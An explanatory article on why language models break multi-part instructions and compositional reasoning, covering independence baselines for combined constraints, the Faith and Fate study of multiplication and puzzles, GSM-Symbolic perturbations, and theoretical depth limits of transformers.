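# Why language models depart from instructions and reasoning rules, and what combined tasks show about it

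## What an unfaithful output is, and why combined tasks reveal it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text and then trained further to follow instructions, that produces text in reply to a written request. Most real requests have several parts. For example, a user may want a summary under 100 words, in plain language, with no mention of price. A model that handles each part well on its own may still fail to satisfy them all at once. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three rules about the form of the final response, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. They kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied all of its rules in at least one of eight attempts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average across the 14 was 25.1%. None of the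 14 is among the newest models of late 2026.

### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then usually takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). It appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. This left-to-right process is called autoregressive generation (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). No step checks the output against the user's rules, so a request for exactly three paragraphs affects the output only by changing the probabilities. A model that has begun a sentence with the wrong word also cannot go back and replace it.

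The probabilities come from a transformer, the standard design for language models. It holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention gathers information from the current position and the earlier ones, while a feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the existing vector. For layer ℓ, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

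h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) describes information as moving horizontally between tokens and vertically through the layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out has to continue in the written text.

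A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and every result in it becomes input for the tokens that follow. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought first, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, learned without any human-written examples of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, R1-Zero was rewarded for using the required format and for reaching a correct final result, which software checked by matching answers or running code. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example conversations and further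 rounds of training. The accuracy reward depends on the final result, and does not test whether each written step is right or whether the answer came from those steps.

### Three departures from a request

An output is faithful if it satisfies every instruction and its answer follows from the steps the task requires. (Many papers use the word more narrowly, for written reasoning that reflects the computation behind an answer.) An output is unfaithful if it breaks an instruction, gets a step wrong or gives an answer that the steps don't support.

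Xu and colleagues give a small example of a broken instruction. A user asked for a poem in which an explanation follows every quoted phrase, and two turns later added a rule that each new sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule and got two of the three links between sentences right. But its second sentence ended with "sea" and its third began with "Sea-light", so the checking program rejected the poem.

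Long multiplication of 7 × 49 gives a simple example of a faulty step. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so one writes 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34, so the product is 343. A model that drops the carry gets 283. A model may also skip the procedure and still get some digits right, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found this shortcut in models' partly correct answers.

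An answer is unsupported when the written steps lead to a different one. Suppose the correct answer is 343. The steps may arrive at 343 while the final line gives 353, or they may arrive at 283 while the final line gives 343. In the second case the answer is correct, but the output is still unfaithful because the number cannot have come from the written reasoning. This case is easier to miss, since anyone who grades only final answers will count it as a success.

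An unfaithful output is different from a factual error. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Sydney" is wrong but follows the instruction, while "The capital is Canberra" is accurate but uses too many words. Xu and colleagues describe a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that limited a persona's knowledge to early 2023 and required the model to acknowledge the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its social media advice as the state of the platform in June 2024, which would have broken the instruction even if the advice were accurate.

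Reasoning errors are not always clearly separate from gaps in knowledge. A wrong step in a calculation may come from a missing fact, for example if the model has the wrong value for 7 × 9. We can check this by asking it for 7 × 9 alone.

### Parts alone and parts together

A compositional task has parts that a researcher can test separately and that must all come out right. In sequential composition, each step uses the result of the last, as in long multiplication, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses chains of instructions arranged so that checking the final instruction is enough to check the chain. In joint composition, one output must meet many constraints, such as a length, a forbidden word and a layout. These constraints do not depend on one another's results, but a sentence that meets one may violate another. Practical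 work often mixes the two types. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding models chains of twenty requests, where each change had to pass its own tests without breaking a protected set.

The question of whether a system that has the parts can combine them is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learns a language from a phrase book can know one phrase without knowing similar ones. They concluded that minds operate on structured symbols, and that neural networks, which work by learned association, could match this only by implementing a symbolic machine. Lake and Baroni tested whether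 networks generalize systematically in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). In their SCAN test, recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) translated commands such as "jump around right" into sequences of actions. The best network scored 99.8% when a random fifth of the 20,910 commands was held back for testing, but the best score was only 20.8% when the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training. When training included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their uses, the best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the left-turn action also occurs in the translations of many other commands. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq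 model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better results from a modified recurrent network, which suggests that the failure was not common to all neural networks.

Work on language models has kept the basic method of testing the parts alone, testing them together, and attributing the difference to the combination. This attribution is reliable only if the underlying task stays the same. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, point out that several earlier benchmarks changed the task along with the number of instructions, so an apparent effect of adding instructions could have come from a harder task. They tested each of 216 writing tasks in ten versions, with one to ten instructions, and each of 500 Python problems in six versions, with one to six style rules.

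The parts of a combined task also have to be compatible. *VCIFBench* (2026) deliberately includes sets of two or three constraints that a model can satisfy individually but not together. A test that included such sets by accident would count the model's failure to do the impossible as an error. Harada and colleagues mapped the conflicts among their instructions beforehand, and the eight-attempt filter in *ComplexIF* serves the same purpose. The scoring method matters too. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to five instructions, it passed 81.5% of them, while a checking program passed 57.4%. With more instructions, the gap grew to 65.7% against 21.3%. A lenient judge therefore hides the decline that the experiment is meant to measure, which is a good reason to prefer verifiable constraints, which a short program can check.

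### The independence baseline

Two numbers summarise such a test. The per-part rate is the share of single steps or constraints that a model gets right. The all-parts rate is the share of whole tasks in which it gets every one right. If s(i, j) is 1 when part j of task i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for m tasks of k parts each

per-part rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

all-parts rate = (1/m) Σᵢ [s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, k)].

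If a model gets each part of a task right with probability p, and the parts fail independently, it gets all k parts right with probability pᵏ. For ten parts at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, so the model completes about 60% of the tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get each part right almost 99% of the time. A gap between the per-part and whole-task success rates is therefore no evidence that the model has special difficulty combining the parts.

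| Per-part rate | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same law for sequences. If each of N steps has error probability ε, the probability of success is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). This assumes that the errors are independent and that the answer is right only if every step is right.

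If a researcher measures p on the parts alone and the all-parts rate then comes out well below pᵏ, combining the parts has made each one worse. In principle, the failures could instead be spread over more tasks because they rarely fall on the same one, but this can explain only a limited shortfall. Ten parts that each fail 5% of the time can spoil at most 50% of the tasks, so an all-parts rate of 40% would mean that the per-part rate had dropped.

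Harada and colleagues measured this drop in six models from 2024. They predicted the all-parts rate for ten writing instructions by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. When they used rates from tests of each instruction alone, the prediction was off by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used rates measured with the other nine instructions present, it was off by 0.02. So most of the drop beyond the baseline occurred because models followed each instruction less often when the others were present, and multiplying those lower rates accounted for the rest. The drop can be very uneven. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length in 99% of Python programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

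In *ComplexIF*, every model scored above the independence baseline, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making all of their constraints hard to meet, so that failures cluster in those tasks and other tasks have none. The per-part rate also stayed roughly flat, between 33% and 40%, as constraints were added. Harada and colleagues found a decline, but three constraints may be too few to show one.

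Averaging over models of unequal ability produces a similar surplus over pᵏ, even when failures don't cluster within a task. If one model gets 90% of parts right and another gets 10%, their mean is 50%, which predicts 25% for two parts, but the true mean is 41% (81% and 1%). This effect matters when reading pooled figures such as those in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Its 15 models met about 41% of single constraints and met all eight together 5.7% of the time, whereas 0.41⁸ is under 0.1%, even though the failures were nearly independent. The comparison with pᵏ is safest for one model at a time, with a separate rate for each kind of part.

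For sequences, the coding chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* come close to the simple law. The calculation assumes that a model that has passed all earlier requests has a constant chance of failing the next one, and compounds that chance over twenty requests. For the strongest of the ten models, the chance is about 2.8%, which predicts that 56.8% of chains will finish without a failure; 55.7% did. For the weakest, it is about 6%, with 28.7% predicted and 27.5% observed. The prediction was slightly too high for all ten models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. However, the constant rate describes the average chain, and individual chains differ greatly. Of the 280 chains, every model failed 44 on the first attempt and no model failed 46. If failures were independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group.

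## Faith and Fate: three combined tasks and the evidence of pattern matching

A model that multiplies two numbers correctly may have carried out long multiplication, or it may have recognized pieces of the problem from its training data and supplied the results that went with them. A score on familiar problems can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict correct answers. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tried to distinguish them using three tasks whose intermediate steps they could write down and check. They concluded that the models of the time mostly matched patterns. Those models are now several generations old, but the argument is still relevant, though some parts of it are stronger than others.

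### A procedure as a graph

A computation graph is a diagram of a procedure. Each node is a value, with arrows pointing to it from the values used to compute it. For long multiplication, Dziri and colleagues allowed five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying, and joining digits. With these operations, the graph for 7 × 49 has eleven nodes.

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
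|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits in the question |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | the last digit of 63, and the carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | the last digit of 34, and the carry |
| 5 | 343 | the digits 3, 4 and 3 joined |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Reasoning depth is the highest layer number, here 5, and estimates how many steps must be done in sequence. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, or 11/5 = 2.2. Reasoning width is meant to estimate how many values a solver must hold in memory at once. It is formally defined as the most common value among the nodes' shortest distances from an input, but the useful number is presumably how many nodes share that distance, which is three here.

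Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit multiplications, while 7 × 49 takes two. Many of the nine don't depend on each other, so average parallelism rises along with depth.

Teaching a model the procedure requires turning the graph into text, with every value appearing after the values it depends on. "Faith and Fate" does this with templates that produce a fixed style of chain of thought, called a scratchpad in the paper. For multiplication, the team tried several wordings, from brief to very detailed, and kept the one that worked best.

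### The tasks and the results

The multiplication problems used numbers of up to five digits.

Einstein's puzzle describes a row of houses, each with one resident, and the solver uses a list of clues to fill in a table of the residents' attributes, such as name, favourite sport and car. In one three-house example, Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis lover lives next to the soccer lover. No clue gives Eric's house, but the tennis and soccer lovers are neighbours, so the basketball lover must live at one end of the row. Arnold has the third house, so Eric lives in the first. The nodes of the puzzle's graph are partly filled tables, and each step fills whichever cells need the fewest clues.

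The third task gives a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and asks for the selection with the largest sum in which no two chosen numbers are neighbours. The standard method is dynamic programming, which builds the solution from those of smaller problems. Let aᵢ be the number at position i and S(i) the best sum available from that position onwards. The solver either skips aᵢ or takes it and gives up the next number, so

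S(i) = max(S(i+1), aᵢ + S(i+2), 0),

where the zero covers the case in which taking nothing is best. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, working backwards from the end gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. The best sum is 8, from choosing 3 and 5.

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested several models on 500 examples of each task. When asked directly, ChatGPT got 55% of 3-by-3-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. Adding a few solved examples to the request made little difference to multiplication and the sum task, and none to the puzzle. Examples that also showed the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but accuracy still fell towards zero as the problems grew.

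These models might have seen too few examples of the tasks, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on the tasks themselves. For multiplication, they generated every problem up to 4-by-2 and 3-by-3 digits, about 1.8 million question-and-answer pairs, and held back a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. The sum task had about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and the puzzle had about 41,000 examples with up to four houses and four attributes. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on held-out problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger multiplication problems, lists of six to ten numbers, and larger puzzles.

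GPT-3 was also trained on written steps, this time with multiplication examples of up to 3 by 2 digits. It was again almost perfect within the trained range and failed on deeper or wider graphs.

Faith and Fate also tested two possible explanations for the model's failures. The first was that it needed more training, since some networks begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon known as grokking. The team continued for 420,000 training steps on question-and-answer pairs and 30,000 on written solution steps, which cost $50,000 and $40,000 respectively, and saw no late improvement outside the trained sizes. The second was that GPT-3's tokens, which can hold several digits, might obscure the digit columns. The team trained GPT2-XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million products of up to 4 by 4 digits, with one token per digit, and it still could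 not answer 3-by-3 problems. Those problems were within its trained range, so its difficulty was more in learning multiplication than in extending it to larger numbers.

A model that had learned the general rule should have handled one more digit. But its failure doesn't establish pattern matching, because a network could learn a real procedure that works only for numbers of the lengths it was trained on, for example because it identifies each column by its position in the text. To argue for pattern matching in particular, Dziri and colleagues needed to examine which answers the model got right and how it reached them.

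### Digits that come out right without the procedure

Wrong products were often partly right. To predict which parts a model could guess, the team used relative information gain, which measures how much a set of input digits X reduces the uncertainty about an output digit Y:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how unpredictable Y is, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once we know X. The ratio is 0 if X contains no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

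The last digits of the two factors together score exactly 1 because they determine the last digit of the product. One of them alone still scores 0.22, since some digits greatly narrow the possibilities. For example, a factor ending in 0 always gives a product ending in 0. The leading digits of the two factors score about 0.79 for the leading digit of the product (with a leading zero added to short products) because they fix the product's approximate size. For the product's digits next to its first and last digits, the best pair of input digits scores only about 0.1.

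The models behaved as predicted. Even at problem sizes where they almost never got a whole product right, they often got the first and last digits, the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros. In the sum task, the first number's value scores 0.69 as a predictor of whether that number belongs in the selection, and the first three numbers together score 0.97. Models got that first decision right more often than any other.

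A correct last digit is weak evidence of a shortcut, since long multiplication also gets it from a single one-digit product. Getting the first digit right is stronger evidence, because long multiplication produces it last, after all the carries, while a rough estimate of size gives it almost immediately.

Small recent models also give wrong answers that are close to the right size. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed no written steps or tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A smaller Qwen model showed a weaker version of this effect, and the Llama and Gemma models showed none. Getting a digit wrong but correctly odd or even fits neither a complete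 procedure nor the recall of stored results, which suggests that choosing between those two explanations is too simple.

### Whether solved pieces occur in the training data

Dziri and colleagues then looked for a direct link between success and training examples. They counted how often each node's full computation, meaning the node and everything that leads to it, occurred in the fine-tuning data. In 7 × 49, the full computation of 34 includes 28, the carried 6, the 63 that the 6 came from, and the three original digits. At a given depth, full computations from correctly answered problems had occurred significantly more often than those from incorrectly answered ones, in both multiplication and the sum task. The researchers inferred that the models solve a problem by matching its parts to subgraphs from their training data.

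This correlation can arise in other ways. A partial result that depends on only a few digits will recur often in the training data, but it is also easier to compute. Grouping the pieces by depth only partly separates frequency from ease, because two pieces of equal depth can still involve different numbers of digits.

The measurement may also be flawed. The informal description refers to the computations needed to solve a problem, but the formal definition takes the pieces from the graph the model wrote. If so, any piece containing a mistake has no match, because the training graphs contain only correct calculations. Wrong answers would then score lower even for a model that had fully learned the rule but sometimes made mistakes.

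A more convincing test would remove certain pieces from the training data, keep others of equal difficulty, and check whether accuracy falls only on problems that need the missing pieces. Lake and Baroni's experiment with "jump" was a test of this kind, because they controlled which combinations the network was trained on.

### Four fates for a node

The last part of the analysis compared the graph a model wrote with the correct one, node by node. A node is fully correct if it and every node leading to it have the right values, correctly computed. A local error is a wrong computation from correct inputs. A propagation error is a correct computation from at least one wrong input. A restoration error is a right value from a wrong computation.

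Suppose a model works on 7 × 49 and writes 7 × 9 = 56, which is a local error. It correctly takes 6 as the last digit and carries 5, adds 28 + 5 = 33, and ends up with 336. Everything after the 56 is a propagation error. If the model had written 56 and then carried 6, the 6 would be a restoration error, since it is the right carry for the true product, 63, but doesn't follow from 56.

GPT-4, given worked examples, and GPT-3, trained on written steps, got nearly all nodes in the early layers fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Dziri and colleagues think this suggests that models can perform single steps, perhaps from memory, but fail to plan and combine them.

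These error counts can be explained without pattern matching. In the example, one local error led to six propagation errors, although the model combined its results correctly. Any solver that occasionally gets a step wrong, even a careful person, will produce more propagation errors than local ones in a deep graph. The proofs in *Faith and Fate* that accuracy decays exponentially with the number of steps rely on this kind of accumulation and don't assume pattern matching.

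Restoration errors are better evidence, because applying the rules to a wrong value would not normally restore the right one. They were common in the sum task and the puzzle but rare in multiplication. However, 82.3% of the correct final answers to 4-by-2-digit multiplication problems had at least one error in the graph, which is another sign that the answers did not depend on the steps. The training examples with written steps included no problems of this size.

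The proposed explanation is that products occur in ordinary training text far more often than the steps behind them, so a model may remember the answer but not the steps. This is plausible because the model failed on most problems of this size, and the ones it got right may have been familiar. But the model could also have computed some of these products internally, without relying on the steps it had written. The researchers could not tell which had happened because they had no access to the models' internal activity. They also acknowledged that writing out the steps differently might have changed the results.

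The experiments are good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn a procedure that worked on problems larger than those it was trained on, and that some of its correct answers did not come from its steps. They are weaker evidence that it succeeded by matching subgraphs, and even weaker evidence of a limit on transformers in general.

### Changing the surface of a problem

Another way to detect pattern matching is to change a problem without changing its solution method. A solver that understands the method should do about as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance to remembered problems should do worse. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used this approach on GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions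 of the test. They ran these on 25 models, most of them small open models, but also GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the new versions, often by more than a standard deviation. Some of the original questions may have leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

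The team also found the spread between versions striking, since only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But chance alone can produce a large spread on a test of 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the expected spread smaller, but 12 to 15 points is still not obviously more than chance would produce. It is harder to attribute to chance that so many models' scores moved in the same direction. However, all the models took the same 100 original questions, which could have been slightly easier than the new ones.

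Mirzadeh and colleagues next changed the number of clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the total $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes it $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause in every model they present, and the falls grew larger. If each clause added one step with a fixed chance of error, the falls would get smaller, because fewer correct answers would remain to be lost. So the result points to something beyond the independence baseline, unless the later clauses add more than one step each. The discount clause plausibly does, because the solver has to compare the bill with a threshold and then reduce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also caution that clauses and steps do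 not match exactly.

Their best-known test adds an irrelevant remark to a math problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview's significantly. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the remark did not help several of them, though some weaker models improved a lot.

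This is the best evidence in the study. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model trained on many of them can pick up the habit of using every number it is given. That habit is a pattern in the sense intended, but it concerns understanding the question rather than calculating. Apart from the needless subtraction, both models did the kiwi arithmetic correctly.

### Easy questions asked again and again

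The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, tests whether they are also consistent. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

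They compare how often a model gets a question right at least once with how often it gets it right every time. The top five of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Given four attempts, all five reached 100% of families. But when every repeat and every variant had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

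If a family consists of four prompts with four attempts each, a model needs sixteen correct answers to pass it, so the fall from about 97% to 85.8% doesn't show that rewording the questions hurt accuracy. With independent errors and 97% accuracy, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. Some inconsistency also comes from repeating the same prompt, because the random choice of tokens can change the answer.

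The scores are not error rates for everyday use. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would be shocking. A random sample of simple questions would presumably be easier for the models.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining errors. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, mistakes about position, direction or path make up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. The mix of questions explains part of this, since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. But Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts objects makes its mistake before it starts to combine steps. The exam therefore gives little support to the view that the leading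 models fail simple written problems when the wording changes.

### Multiplication since then

Models can read the numbers in a picture correctly and still fail to multiply them. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) presented 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. In separate checks, the models recognized the numbers over 99% of the time in every form, but their multiplication still failed as the numbers grew. The paper measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 10 × 10 = 100, and above that score accuracy was often close to zero. This score predicted failure nearly as well as more detailed counts of the steps, so the size of the calculation still matters in the way that Dziri and colleagues described.

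How much it matters depends on whether the model can write anything down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models that had to answer without written steps after seeing ten solved examples. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 got less than 60% of three-digit ones right in 2023. But on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, Qwen3.5-397B got almost none right.

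Models can multiply much larger numbers when they write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports multiplication scores for several models at different reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right.

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
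| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

Newer models have since replaced these 2025 ones, but GPT-5's result still counts against one of the stronger claims in the 2023 paper. Dziri and colleagues suggested that writing from left to right is a fundamental obstacle that spelling out the steps cannot remove. GPT-5 also writes from left to right, and more reasoning took it from 14% to 98%. The weaker claim about pattern matching is harder to settle from such scores. A model can be accurate because it has learned the general procedure or because its training covered problems of that size thoroughly, and OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5's training to tell which. Giving GPT-5 the test that GPT-3 failed, on problems a step beyond the trained range, would require knowing where that range ends.

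Many users never encounter this problem because, as Bolton and colleagues note, commercial models often use a program for larger sums. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) measures the benefit of tools on a different task, working through logical circuits of increasing depth. On the shallowest circuits, two frontier models got 10 and 6 out of 10 right without tools, and both got all 10 right with a tool that runs code. On deeper circuits, accuracy without tools fell as low as 1%, compared with 88% (44 out of 50) with the tool.

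All three original tasks can be handled this way. Dziri and colleagues published short Python programs for multiplication and the sum task, and used existing solver software for the puzzles. A model with a code tool has to express the problem correctly, and the computer then carries out every step. This prevents dropped carries but not misread questions. If a model wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis from the total, its program will do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong answer, 185.

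## What a transformer can compute and what training teaches it

GPT-3 failed to multiply numbers longer than those in its training data. Either no setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would have made it multiply correctly, or such a setting existed and training did not find it. The first explanation concerns expressivity, meaning what a network can compute at all, and the second concerns learnability. Different training may be enough if the model could express the task but hasn't learned it, whereas a model that cannot express the task needs more layers, written steps or a tool.

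### What one layer can pass on

The simplest sequential task is function composition, which means looking something up and then using the result for a second lookup. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother. The answer is f(g(John)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough.

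Their proof involves three people. Faye knows all of f, Grace knows all of g, and Xavier has to answer the question. All three know that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send "Helen", the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know that John's mother is Helen, so she has to describe her entire list of professions. With n people and n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different lists produce the same message. Those lists give somebody different professions, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

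An attention layer has the same problem as Xavier. Each of its heads computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it reads. The average is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from f's tokens, a part from g's tokens and a part from the question. All that the layer receives about f is therefore d numbers per head for the top sum and one for the bottom, where d is the dimension of the head's output. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits, so the layer must sometimes fail if

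H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

If R is the shortfall in bits, the probability of a wrong answer over random functions is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only when the lists contain more than about 5,300 people. At 10,000 people it guarantees an error rate of at least about 17%, and this bound never exceeds a third.

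The limit also applies beyond composition. Peng and colleagues point out that g hardly matters in the proof. One layer would have the same trouble with a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?" if the answer had to come from the position of the last token. The attention at that position is set before it has received the name "Einstein". A second layer removes this difficulty.

### Several layers

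Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a long enough prompt can defeat any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L functions, each applied to the previous result together with part of a query. The prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which the solver needs them, and the query comes last. The proof is for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. Since no position can read later ones, the tokens that describe a function never see the value to which it will apply. A model with L layers cannot solve the task if

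Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. Earlier limits for several layers depended on unproven conjectures, and this one does not. One extra layer is enough to solve the task, even in a model whose size grows only as a power of log n.

The exponent is 1/256 for two layers. With the head sizes above, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so the bound begins to apply at a prompt of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but its bound does not apply to any prompt a person could write.

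Peng and colleagues also give an argument about memory that applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. A program can reproduce such a transformer's computation on N tokens using working memory proportional to log N. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems need more memory than this, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit of logical or arithmetic operations. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve large cases of that problem without writing out intermediate steps.

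The three tasks in *Faith and Fate* resemble such problems, and Peng and colleagues think their result explains much of the failure on them. I doubt this for multiplication, because a problem that is hard for arbitrary circuits can be easy for one particular family of them. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that transformers can in principle multiply without written steps if their internal numbers have unlimited precision.

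### How many steps a model has to write

Written steps lift these limits because the model runs through all its layers again for every token, and each run can read the earlier results. Once the text contains "John's mother is Helen", only one lookup remains. A one-layer transformer can solve the task of Chen and colleagues with L written steps. More generally, a transformer can imitate any computer program if it can write roughly one token per program step.

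Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that the intermediate results a model writes serve as stored values. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed words such as "carry" and kept only numbers and symbols. In one test, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was calculating 8493 × 7, and the model used the altered value, reaching 59471 instead of 59451.

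Each step still has to be small enough for one pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model that split 983 × 43 into six partial products and got all six right. It then had to add them in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

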